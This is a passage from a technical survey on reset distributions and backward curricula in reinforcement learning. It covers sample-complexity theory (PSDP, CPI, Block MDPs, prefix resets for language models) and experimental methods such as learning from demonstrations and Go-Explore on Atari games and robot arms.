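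PSDP starts with the second step. Over states from μ, action 0 earns 1/2 on average and action 1 earns 1/2 + γ. When γ is tiny, PSDP can't reliably distinguish the two from a finite sample and has a substantial chance of choosing action 0. On its own, this mistake reduces the reward by only γ in either state that μ covers.

PSDP then chooses the wrong first action. If the second action is 0, action 1 earns 1 from s and 0 from s′, and action 0 earns the reverse. Weighted by μ, action 0 averages 3/4 and action 1 averages 1/4, so PSDP chooses 0. From the real start, its policy goes to the poor state and earns 0, whereas the best policy in the class earns 1 + γ. For any fixed γ, enough samples would identify the better second action, but for every sample size there is a smaller γ for which that many samples are too few.

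The best response to the faulty second step is action 1 in s and action 0 in s′. A complete class would contain this rule, and PSDP would lose only γ. With constant rules, the learner must choose one action for both states, and the unreachable state has three times the weight. Useless starting states can therefore change which action the learner chooses when the class forces states to share an action. In the combination lock of the previous section, resets to a jammed lock only wasted trials, because the learner could choose its action separately in each state.

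CPI has the same weakness. Li points out that if CPI starts from the policy that always takes action 0, it stops immediately because no candidate in the class looks better under μ. The much cruder method of trying all four action sequences from s quickly finds one that earns about 1.

One way to rule out such traps is to allow only reset distributions that some mixture of policies in Π would produce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a realizable policy class is then enough for PSDP to converge, but the number of samples it needs can grow like C^H. They also construct tasks where this growth occurs, because small errors at late steps multiply as PSDP works back to the start.

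### A combination lock with disguised states

These failures concern particular algorithms. To show that no algorithm can succeed, Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a version of the combination lock in which the learner can't recognize where it is.

A learner that records which actions it has tried in each state can soon map an ordinary lock by trying a new action each time it returns to a state. In the harder version, each step has a hidden good state and a hidden bad state, and the learner sees only an observation drawn at random from an enormous set belonging to the current hidden state. No observation belongs to two hidden states, so in principle the learner could tell from any one of them whether the lock has jammed. But it almost never sees the same observation twice and doesn't know which observations belong to which state. A task with a few hidden states and many observations of each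 is called a Block MDP.

Π consists of all 2^H fixed action sequences, exactly one of which opens the lock. This class is policy complete. Coverability is also good, with a coefficient of 2 however many observations there are. The coefficient adds up each observation's highest probability of being reached under any policy, and these probabilities sum to 1 over the good observations and 1 over the bad ones.

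The learner even has a generative model, which lets it test any action in any observation it specifies. This only helps if it can find good observations, and each step has 2^H good ones and 2^(2H) bad ones. With H = 20, only about one observation in a million is good. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from Π within 1/8 of the best needs a number of samples exponential in H. A good μ exists in this task, but finding it is as hard as opening the lock by guesswork. The same limit applies to a local simulator because it is weaker than a generative model.

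Supplying μ removes this obstacle, because PSDP can handle a complete class. The next theorem assumes that μ is supplied but not that the class is complete. Each step of the lock now also has decoy states, which ordinary episodes never reach. Correct actions lead from decoy to decoy, just as they lead from good state to good state, but the rewards at the last step are reversed. The action that earns 1 in a good state earns 0 in a decoy, and vice versa. An episode that has reached a bad state earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At each step after the first, μ puts probability 1/4 on good states, 1/4 on decoys and 1/2 on bad states, so the concentrability coefficient is only 4.

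Suppose the learner resets to some step and plays a sequence of actions to the end.

- If every action is correct, it earns 1 from a good state, 0 from a decoy and 1/2 on average from a bad state.
- If only the last action is wrong, it earns 0 from a good state, 1 from a decoy and 1/2 on average from a bad state.
- If an earlier action is wrong, it ends in a bad state wherever it began and earns 1/2 on average.

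The reward averages exactly 1/2 in all three cases. Rewards from resets therefore contain no information about the combination, and the learner has to guess it from the ordinary start, which again takes exponentially many samples. Π isn't even realizable here, because the best last action differs between good states and decoys, while a fixed sequence takes the same last action in both.

### Realizable classes under μ-resets

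That construction left open whether a realizable class would be enough. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) shows that it is not, even if μ covers every policy, inside or outside Π, with a coefficient of at most 4. Li obtained the results with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro.

Li's lock has what the paper calls verifier states, from which the learner earns the top reward if all its remaining actions are correct. With resets to verifier states at every step, the learner could work out the combination from the last action to the first, as PSDP would. But μ includes verifier states only in the first half of the episode. From there, the learner must get about H/2 or more actions right in a row before the rewards differ from those of a wrong sequence. Resets to the second half land only in states where the actions make no difference. Leaving verifier states out of the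 second half doesn't worsen the concentrability coefficient, because it counts only states that some policy reaches from the ordinary start, and no policy reaches verifier states from there.

Pushforward concentrability closes this gap. It is the largest ratio of any transition's probability to the probability that μ gives the next state. A small value means that μ covers whatever can follow any state, including states that ordinary episodes never reach. In the two-step task above, it is infinite because s′ can lead to the third state, which μ never draws.

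With a realizable class and a bounded pushforward coefficient C_push, PSDP's error can grow by a factor of up to 2C_push at each step back towards the start. Li's BlockPSDP divides the episode into √H blocks of √H steps and learns one block at a time, from last to first. Within a block, it acts at random and keeps the episodes whose actions match a candidate policy. This increases the number of samples needed by a factor of A^√H, but errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. The total number of samples grows like (A·C_push)^(2√H), and Li proves that the dependence on √H in the exponent is unavoidable.

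For H = 100, two actions and C_push = 4, the main factor is 8^20, or about 10^18. PSDP's bound contains a factor of about 10^182. Both numbers are too large to be usable, so the result is useful in practice only for showing how much the kind of coverage matters. In the table below, "exponential" refers to the worst case.

| Access | Complete class | Realizable class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
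| Generative model, low coverability, μ not supplied | Exponential in H | Exponential in H | Exponential in H |
| μ-resets covering all policies | Polynomial | Exponential in H | Exponential in H |
| μ-resets with pushforward coverage | Polynomial | Exponential in √H | Exponential in H |
| Hybrid resets with pushforward coverage, Block MDPs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### Returning to the same state

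The last row of the table gives the positive result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Hybrid resets let the learner draw a state from μ and then return to it any number of times, which is enough to identify the decoys. At the last step, the learner resets to one observation many times and tries both actions. If each action earns a reward of 1 half the time, the state is bad. Otherwise, the state belongs to one of two groups that reward opposite actions. The learner can then go back one step, check which group each action leads to, and repeat this for each earlier step until it reaches the start.

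Their algorithm, PLHR, generalizes this procedure:

1. Draw a moderate number of observations from μ at each step. These become the states of a small model called a policy emulator.
2. Starting from the last step, try each action in each stored observation and record which new observations follow.
3. The new observations are almost never among the stored ones, so match them by behaviour. Reset to a new observation, run a set of test policies from it, and link it to stored observations from which those policies earn similar rewards.
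4. Use the links to estimate how the emulator moves between stored observations. If its predictions later disagree with fresh roll-outs, correct the estimates and repeat the affected steps.
5. Calculate the value of every policy in Π inside the emulator and return the best.

The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of hidden states, C_push, A, H and log |Π|, with no condition on Π. Without any such structure, the learner has to use brute force, by trying random action sequences, mapping every observation, or testing each policy separately. In the disguised lock with H = 20, each of these methods takes more than a million episodes. The theorem covers only Block MDPs, and whether hybrid resets are as powerful in broader families of tasks is an open problem.

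Mhammedi and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about using a local simulator alone. Their algorithm works without μ if the task has low coverability and the learner is given a class of value functions that contains Q*, the action values of an optimal policy. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the coverability coefficient, H and the logarithm of the size of the value class. No known algorithm for ordinary episodes achieves this under such weak assumptions.

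Resets help here by solving the double-sampling problem. In a correct value function, the value of an action equals the average of the reward plus the value of the next state, and the learner rejects candidates that violate this rule. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct prediction is 1/2, but each observed outcome differs from it by 1/2, so the squared error is always 1/4. From single outcomes, the learner can't distinguish this unavoidable noise from error in the prediction. With a local simulator, it can return to the state, repeat the action many times, and compare the prediction with the average outcome.

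SimGolf keeps all value functions that pass this test, acts on the most optimistic one, and uses the new data to eliminate more of them. It needs few episodes but far too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient under stronger assumptions about coverage and the value functions.

Earlier work on local simulators, including a 2022 paper by Yin and others, assumed that values are linear in a known list of features. Then a few informative state-action pairs, known as a core-set, determine the values everywhere else. With two features, for example, the exact values of two suitable pairs fix both coefficients. The learner returns to these pairs to estimate their values accurately. Mhammedi and colleagues explain that a core-set is hard to define for neural networks because they extrapolate less predictably.

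These results are compatible with the disguised lock, which has a coverability coefficient of 2 and allows even stronger access, because the two assume different prior knowledge. A policy class for the lock has to contain only the 2^H action sequences, and picking one takes 20 bits when H = 20. A value function also has to rate each observation, which amounts to labelling it good or bad. Specifying which million or so of a trillion observations are good takes over 20 million bits at every step. If a value class allows every possible labelling, the logarithm of its size is exponential in H, and so is the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues.

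The lock would be easy with a small value class that still contains Q*, because the class would already contain a lot of information about which observations are good. Taking the best action under each function converts any value class into a policy class of at most the same size, but Li notes that the reverse doesn't hold. Value-based learning therefore starts from a stronger assumption, and resets let it make full use of that assumption.

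### Text as a tree of prefixes

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, describes text generation as a tree. The root is the prompt, each node is a prefix, and each branch adds a token. Only one path leads to any node, so the probability that a policy reaches a prefix is the product of its probabilities for the tokens along that path. If a model with policy ρ wrote the prefixes in μ, the coverage ratio for a policy π is

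d(prefix)/μ(prefix) = the product over tokens of π(token | text so far) / ρ(token | text so far)

In the corridor, many different walks end on the same square, and their probabilities add up. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the ratio equals the importance weight for those tokens and grows just as fast. If π gives each token of some 2,000-token prefix 1.05 times the probability that ρ does, the ratio is about 2 × 10^42. A reset removes this weight from the update, but the coverage coefficient still includes the mismatch.

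Covering every policy is infeasible. With a vocabulary of K tokens there are K^h prefixes of length h, and for each one some policy reaches it with certainty. The maximum probabilities of reaching each prefix therefore sum to K^h, so no reset distribution μ can have a coefficient below K^h, which exceeds a million even with two tokens and 20 steps. Pushforward coverage is no easier, because each prefix follows with certainty from the previous one given the next token, so μ would still have to cover all K^h prefixes. The last two rows of the table therefore offer no useful guarantee for realizable or arbitrary classes when every prefix counts as a separate state.

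Covering one good policy is a far weaker requirement. The PSDP proof needs the ratio only for the comparison policy, which can be any policy, optimal or not. Suppose a trainer has ten correct traces for a problem. The comparison policy picks one at random and writes it out, while μ picks one at random and cuts it off after h tokens. Both give the same distribution over h-token prefixes for every h, so the coefficient is 1 regardless of vocabulary size or trace length.

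If the trainer loses five of the traces, the coefficient for that comparison policy becomes infinite. But a policy that writes only the remaining five solves the problem just as reliably, and its coefficient is still 1. The trainer needs only one successful route through the tree.

Even with perfect coverage of one good policy, the guarantee requires a very small error per step. The loss is at most H times the average error per step, so with 2,000 tokens the average error must be below 0.00005 per token to guarantee a total loss under 0.1. The guarantee also assumes resets at every prefix length, including zero, and a policy class that is close to complete. A model that could choose separately at each prefix would be complete, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prefixes, so an update that helps after one prefix can do harm after another, much as the constant rules did in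 the two-step task. Experiments are needed to measure the extent of this problem.

Several results from 2026 concern what resets add for language models. Rege considers a base model with a hidden path of correct tokens. On the path, the model gives the correct next token slightly higher probability than any other, and off the path it chooses uniformly. A learner that always samples from the prompt stays on the path only by luck. Seeing the model's full probabilities along each sampled text doesn't help, because the learner fails to reach the informative prefixes. If the learner can return to a prefix it has already built, it can sample the next token repeatedly, append the most frequent one, and repeat the process from the longer prefix.

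For a 100-step path with two possible tokens at each step, where the model picks the correct one 60% of the time, Rege's formulas give about 38,000 single-token samples with resets. Without resets, identifying just the last token of the path takes at least 3 × 10^21 complete samples. This comparison strongly favours resets because the model already prefers the correct token at every step. Rege extends the exponential gap to training on a final reward with a KL penalty, again in a task built around such a path.

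Setlur and colleagues prove a similar worst-case separation for PrefixRL. For some reward function and base model, natural policy gradient, a standard on-policy method, needs exponentially many samples in H, while the same method with prefixes needs polynomially many. The reduction comes from learning backwards, as in the combination lock. This is a worst case for ordinary training, so it doesn't show how large the reduction usually is.

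A trainer can avoid the coverage problem by resetting only to states that the current model reaches, but the guarantee is then weaker. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) analyse this case with CPI in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. They call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, and let p be the share of the model's visited states that are improvable. Assuming that the learner's function class contains the true action values, they compare resets to random visited states with resets to improvable states chosen by an oracle.

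When nearly all the available advantage lies in improvable states, the oracle reduces the number of roll-outs needed by a factor of 1/p² and raises the guaranteed gain per round by a factor of 1/(2p). With p = 0.1, this means 100 times fewer roll-outs and five times the guaranteed gain. The theorem guarantees improvement over the current policy but does not bound the distance from the best one. If the model never reaches an improvable state, p is zero and the algorithm makes no update.

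## Starting along a demonstration in games and robotics

A recording of one successful attempt at a task contains states from every stage of one route through it. A trainer can save these states, start the policy near the end of the recording, and move the start earlier as the policy improves. This method, called a backward curriculum, teaches the last steps first, as PSDP does, but it usually trains one network for the whole task instead of a separate policy for each step.

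### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps to collect keys and jewels. Reaching the first key takes a long series of climbs and jumps, and random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained a policy from one recorded game with this procedure:

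1. Set the reset point to the end of the recording.
2. Start each episode from a saved state, chosen at random from a short stretch that ends at the reset point.
3. Let the current policy play on from there, and update it with PPO.
4. Count the episode as a success if the policy scores at least as much as the demonstrator did from the same state onwards.
5. When at least 20% of episodes succeed, move the reset point slightly earlier. Continue until it reaches the start of the game.

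The policy needs a memory of recent events, so the trainer fills that memory by replaying a few demonstrated actions before each starting state. The update leaves out these actions, as PrefixRL leaves out the supplied text from its own update.

Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The demonstration lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points. The trained policy scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, while the best earlier method in their comparison scored 41,098. The trained policy picked up more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. Training only to copy the recorded actions would not have rewarded either behavior.

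Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and used about 50 billion frames, or roughly 26 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Because the run took so much compute, Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to test the method's reliability. They also had to tune the randomness of the policy's actions carefully. Too little randomness stopped the policy from finding alternatives, and too much led to too many mistakes to match the demonstrator over a whole game. If serious mistakes occur at a constant rate, a policy that matches the score in 20% of 12-minute games can make only one every seven and a half minutes on average.

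### Whether the order of the starts matters

A simpler method is to save states from a person's game and start each episode from any one of them. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) did this with 100 states from Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames of training, the policy averaged 379 points, compared with 177 for random play. Hosu and Rebedea tested the policy from other saved human states, so the score doesn't measure play from the start of the game.

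Hosu and Rebedea also tried using human play as training data. They mixed 1.2 million frames of it with the learner's own experience, and the resulting policy averaged 218 points. But that policy trained for only 15 million frames, so the comparison with resets is uneven.

Salimans and Chen report that moving the starting point backwards was vital for getting any benefit from their demonstration, and that a schedule fixed in advance didn't work well enough on Montezuma's Revenge. They scored much higher than Hosu and Rebedea, but that alone is weak evidence for this, because they also trained for 1,000 times as many frames and used a larger network.

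In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) compared the two orders. Their backward curriculum follows a fixed schedule. In mazes, the policy first starts fewer than four steps from the end of the demonstration, then four to seven steps away, and so on back to the beginning. They trained on 100 mazes with a demonstration of the shortest path through each. The policy came within five steps of the shortest path in all 100 mazes with the backward curriculum, in 91 with random starts along the demonstration, and in none with ordinary starts.

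The order mattered much more in Pommerman, a game of up to 800 steps in which four players try to blow each other up. In one version that rewarded only winning, the policy became a strong player with the backward curriculum but learned almost nothing from random or ordinary starts. In a simplified mathematical model, Resnick and colleagues found that random starts along a path of M steps need about M times as many samples as the backward order. Only about one random start in M falls right next to the part of the path the policy has already mastered, where it can most easily learn something new.

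Starting episodes at random points in a demonstration can be enough for a short task. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements, with a reward at every step for matching the recording. Each episode starts at a random moment of the recording, a method called reference state initialization. If every episode of a backflip began on the ground, jumping would at first lower the reward, because the character couldn't yet land. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets it practise landing before it can jump properly.

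On a scale from 0 to 1, the backflip scored 0.791 with these starts and 0.730 without them. The scores understate the difference, because the character trained without them only made a small hop backwards and never flipped. For walking and a spinning kick, the starts barely changed the score. Most of these results come from a single training run. The backflip lasts only 1.75 seconds, so every starting point is close to the landing.

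*DiscoDemo* (2026), a robotics system, runs backward curricula on 20 demonstrations at once and randomly varies where episodes start. For each demonstration, about half of the episodes start at the current reset point, a quarter start one step later, an eighth two steps later, and so on. The reset point moves earlier only when at least nine of the last ten episodes from it have succeeded, compared with a threshold of 20% in Montezuma's Revenge.

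### Resets combined with imitation

A trainer can use the same demonstrations both for resets and as examples to imitate. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) did this with a simulated robot arm that had to stack blocks. People recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. The training rewarded the policy for finishing the task and trained it to imitate the demonstrated actions, except where a learned value function gave the policy's own action at least as high a value. In a second version, some episodes also started from randomly chosen demonstration states.

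The table gives the success rates from ordinary starts. The policy received a reward either for the complete tower only or for each block in place.

| Blocks in the tower | Reward | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complete tower | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Complete tower | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Complete tower | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Each block | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Each block | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Each block | 4% | 32% |

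Resets helped most where the policy got stuck without them. With a reward for each block, adding another block risks knocking down the tower, so the policy tends to stop early. Starting from taller towers lets it learn that continuing can earn more reward. When the policy could learn the whole task without resets, adding them made it worse. Nair and colleagues explain that resets shift practice towards the later stages and make the learned values unrealistically high.

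Each method had only five training runs for three blocks, two each for four and five blocks, and one for six, so the small differences between these figures may be due to chance. Resets also didn't replace imitation, because the policy solved none of the longer tasks unless it was trained to imitate the demonstrated actions.

### Growing the starts outward from the goal

For some tasks, it is easier to set up a finished state than to demonstrate how to reach it. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) need only one such state, for example a key already turned in its lock. They take random actions from it for 50 steps at a time and save the states they pass through, so every saved state is physically possible. They then train the policy from a sample of these states and keep those where it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.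 More random actions from those states produce the next set of starts, and each round also includes some older starts so that the policy doesn't forget how to succeed from them.

Florensa and colleagues tested this with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock, starting from any feasible position within 40 centimetres. Training directly on starts from this whole region gave success rates of about 10% for the ring and 2% for the key. In 14% of the test starts for the ring task, the ring was already on the peg, so direct training did receive rewards, but it succeeded only from starts very near the goal. The outward curriculum learned to succeed from many distant positions. Without the 10–90% filter, it learned more slowly but still did better than direct training.

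Moving start states away from a goal is an older idea. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an earlier robot system that estimated closeness to the goal from the goal's apparent size in the camera image.

Expanding the set of start states outward from the goal works only if random actions can lead back to the ordinary starts. Random actions can't reassemble a broken object, for example. Even when every move is reversible, they may explore places that don't matter to the task. In the maze experiment of Resnick and colleagues, the method of Florensa and colleagues came within five steps of the shortest path in 51 of 100 mazes, while the backward curriculum did so in all 100. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) moves the start backward along a demonstration because random actions seldom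 reach the difficult states. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that a biased set of generated starts can make the policy overfit or can slow the expansion.

A newer robotics method uses neither demonstrations nor a curriculum. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate four kinds of starting states in a simulator:

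- The object is on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- The object is on the table and the gripper is close to it.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, with the gripper touching it.

The method, called OmniReset, starts each episode from a random state in this collection. It runs very many simulations in parallel, so each update includes successes near the goal even while most other starts still fail. This helps the policy retain what it has learned near the goal and extend it to earlier states. The policy also has to learn on its own how to move between the four kinds of states. In a drawer-insertion task, it flipped the drawer repeatedly and pushed it in, without ever gripping it firmly. Part of the reward is for moving the object closer to the goal, so the resets aren't the policy's only guidance.

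### Handing over from a guide policy

All these methods put the environment directly into a chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by starting every episode from the usual initial state. An existing policy, the guide, acts for the first h steps, and the new policy being trained acts for the rest of the episode. At first, h is about the number of steps the guide needs to complete the task. Whenever the two policies together reach a performance threshold, h is reduced, until the new policy acts alone. The guide can be a policy trained on demonstrations or a hand-written program.

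Episodes take longer with a guide than with a reset because the guide has to replay the early steps. In the 20-step combination lock described earlier, learning backwards took 40 trials and 420 actions with resets, but would take 40 full episodes, or 800 actions, with a perfect guide. An imperfect guide also wastes some episodes. If it has a 95% chance of taking the right action at each step, it gets through the first 19 steps in only 38% of episodes.

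Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide can reduce the number of samples from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. Their lower bound uses a combination lock and a learner that explores with random actions until it finds a reward. The upper bound assumes that the guide covers an optimal policy's states with a finite concentrability coefficient, C. For a task with S states, A actions and horizon H, the loss after T samples is at most of the order of

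C × H^(5/2) × S^(1/2) × A / T^(1/2)

If the horizon doubles and nothing else changes, keeping the same loss takes 32 times as many samples. The guide can choose bad actions as long as it visits the right states often enough.

The proof covers a simplified version that trains only the first step after the hand-over, which makes it equivalent to PSDP. The version used in the experiments also trains all later steps. Some exploration methods need only polynomially many samples even without a guide, but they require uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get with neural networks.

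In one experiment, a simulated arm had to lift any object from a bin, using only camera images. The guide was a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations. The table gives final success rates, averaged over three runs, for the hand-over method, imitation alone, and two reinforcement learning methods, AW-Opt and QT-Opt, that use the same demonstrations. The hand-over method also uses QT-Opt to train the new policy.

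| Demonstrations | Imitation alone | AW-Opt | QT-Opt | Hand-over, moving earlier | Hand-over at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 33% | 0% | 91% | 89% |
| 200 | 23% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 93% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 95% | 94% |

With 20 demonstrations, a guide that succeeded only 19% of the time was enough to train a policy that succeeded 91% of the time. With 200 or more, the other reinforcement learning methods did about as well. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, 20 demonstrations gave a success rate of 54% with the hand-over and 44% with AW-Opt.

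Handing over at random times slowed learning at first but worked almost as well in the end. The order mattered more when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze. With 100,000 recorded steps, the robot scored 87 out of 100 when the hand-over moved earlier as training went on, 56 when it came at random times, and 33 without a guide. With a million steps, training without a guide scored 93 and moving the hand-over earlier scored 91. With only 1,000 steps, every method scored zero, so the guide still has to reach some useful states.

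### Poor demonstrations, random events and new starts

A demonstration doesn't have to be very good. Resnick and colleagues also trained on maze demonstrations that were 10 steps longer than necessary, and the policy still came within five steps of the shortest path in 99 of 100 mazes. These mazes had shorter best paths than the ones with perfect demonstrations, which may have made them easier. In Pommerman, the curriculum also worked with recordings of the runner-up, although results varied more between runs.

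A demonstration that goes in the wrong direction is more harmful. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze with a shortcut near the start and a demonstration that takes a long detour. A backward curriculum would spend most of its early training on the detour, whereas a policy that always starts at the beginning could find the shortcut sooner. A bad guide can cause similar delays, as in Uchendu and colleagues' example of a guide that stands still in a small maze. The new policy gets very little time to act until the hand-over moves earlier, so learning may be slower than with random exploration.

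Random events test whether the policy can recover after leaving the demonstrated path. Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic, and Salimans and Chen's policy scored 74,500 with little randomness in its actions. When they made the game repeat the previous action with probability 25% at each frame, the average score fell to 10,000. When they instead replaced 1% of the policy's actions with short bursts of random ones, the average was 8,400. Waiting up to 30 steps before starting did little harm. They observed informally that the same disturbances also hurt human players, but less.

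Even without such disturbances, the policy rarely reached exactly the same states as the demonstrator, partly because it chose actions at a different rate, so it had to treat similar states alike. This worked in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall, two other Atari games for which Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole curriculum. A backward curriculum can still work in a random environment. Pommerman has unpredictable opponents and random rewards for breaking walls, but these were present throughout training, so the policy could learn to deal with them. Go-Explore later used a backward curriculum with randomness during training.

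A single demonstration helps little if the task can start in many different places. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a branching tree where each episode starts at a random outer tip and ends at the root. Half of the tips lie on the other side of the root from the demonstrated path, so episodes from those tips never meet that path. More demonstrations can help a policy generalize. A policy trained on 100 Pommerman maps won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new maps, with win rates from 18% to 85% depending on the map. In the maze experiments, no method generalized to new mazes, which Resnick and colleagues attribute to training on too few mazes.

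Another remedy is to include the task's ordinary starts in training. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik et al., 2018) does this because all states share the network's parameters, and takes only 10% of the training steps from episodes that begin at saved states. *DiscoDemo* instead switches entirely to ordinary starts, including ones that no demonstration covers, once the policy has learned to complete half of the demonstrated tasks from their beginnings.

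## Go-Explore and returning to archived states

A demonstration provides starting states only if someone can already do the task. Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, collects its own, beginning with only the opening state of a game. It repeatedly returns to a saved state, explores from there, and saves any new states it finds. Once it finds a good route through the game, it trains a policy on that route with a backward curriculum.

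### Detachment and derailment

Before Go-Explore, researchers mostly handled rare rewards with intrinsic motivation, a bonus for reaching states the policy has seldom visited. The best such methods averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall, which has 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, none scored above zero. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, attributed these results largely to two failures they call detachment and derailment.

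Detachment means losing track of a promising place to explore. Suppose a game starts between two mazes. The bonus draws the policy halfway through the west maze, and then some random actions take it into the east maze, which it explores completely. It has already used up the bonus along the path into the west maze, and its network has probably forgotten the way, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored half of that maze. If the bonus grew back over time, the same thing could happen again.

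Derailment means failing to get back to a known state because the policy explores on the way. If a route needs 200 exact actions and the policy makes a random mistake on 5% of them, it completes the route about once in 28,500 attempts. Lowering the error rate to 1% raises the success rate to 13%, but it also makes the policy explore very little once it arrives.

Go-Explore prevents detachment by keeping an archive of states. It prevents derailment by first returning to a state without exploring, and only then acting at random.

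### How the archive grows

An Atari game has far too many states to save them all, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells and saves one state per cell. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen image to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and screens that look the same at this size share a cell. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
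2. Return to the state saved for that cell by restoring the emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add every new cell along the way to the archive, together with the emulator state, the score, and the full list of actions that led there from the start of the game.
5. If a cell is already in the archive but the new route to it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps, replace the saved state and route.

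The search uses no neural network. It returns to a cell by restoring the emulator's saved state. Replaying the saved actions would also work, because the emulator is deterministic, but restoring the state cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

The weights favour cells that are likely to lead somewhere new. *TopoExplore* (2026), a recent extension that keeps the rest of Go-Explore and adds one term to the weight, gives the original formula as

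weight = M × [sum over counts of (w / (v + ε₁)^p + ε₂) + sum of bonuses for missing neighbours + 1]

Here v is one of three counts: how often the search has chosen the cell, how often it has seen it, and how often it has chosen it since last finding something new from there. The constants w and p set the importance of each count, and the small constants ε₁ and ε₂ prevent division by zero and vanishing terms. M favours later levels in Montezuma's Revenge and is 1 in other games. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that, in most experiments, uses only the number of times the search has seen the cell, with a weight of 1/√(v + 1). The search is then about seven times as likely to choose a cell it has seen once as one it has seen 99 times.

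When the search finds a better route to an early cell, it doesn't update existing routes through that cell. The new route may end in a slightly different state of the same cell, and the old continuation might fail from there.

The archive is a reset distribution that the learner builds itself. In Kakade and Langford's chain, someone had to supply a uniform distribution μ over all 50 states, whereas Go-Explore finds states to reset to by repeatedly extending its own routes.

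### From a fixed route to a policy

The search produces lists of actions that work only if the game behaves exactly the same way every time. Go-Explore's second phase, robustification, trains a neural network to play from the screen image while the game varies at random. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward curriculum, with routes from the search in place of a human demonstration. The game starts with up to 30 idle steps, and the emulator uses "sticky actions", repeating the previous action with 25% probability at each frame.

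Only 40% of the training runs on Montezuma's Revenge succeeded with a single route from the search, but all five succeeded with ten routes from separate searches. Training the policy took 2.4 days, compared with the average of 10.8 hours that successful searches needed to complete the first level on one 22-core machine. In the 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues also started some training episodes at the beginning of the game, which sometimes produced a very good policy before the curriculum had moved back that far.

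In 51 of the 57 searches that completed the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited a known bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training.

How much of the game a route covered mattered more than its score. Salimans and Chen's human demonstration scored 71,500 points but didn't complete the third level. The best-informed 2019 searches found routes that scored only 35,200 to 51,900 points but completed all three levels. Later levels are almost identical to the third, so a policy trained on these routes could continue past the third level. It completed about 50 levels on average and scored 666,474 points, nine times the score of Salimans and Chen's policy.

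### Results on Atari and a robot arm

The table gives average scores with both idle starts and sticky actions. "Game knowledge" means that the cells record the character's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and keys. Simple hand-written detectors extract this information from the screen during the search. The final policy in the two-phase versions receives only the screen as input.

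| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| 2019, no game knowledge | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, game knowledge, no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The best earlier scores under sticky actions were 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall. Salimans and Chen's policy was trained without sticky actions and lost most of its score when tested with them. Go-Explore's policies were trained with sticky actions throughout robustification, which probably explains much of their advantage.

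Without game knowledge, the 2021 version beat the average human in all 11 games that were hard to explore or where earlier methods had fallen short of human play. After robustification, the policy sometimes scored lower than the search had. In Gravitar, the search reached 13,385 points, but the final policy averaged 7,588.

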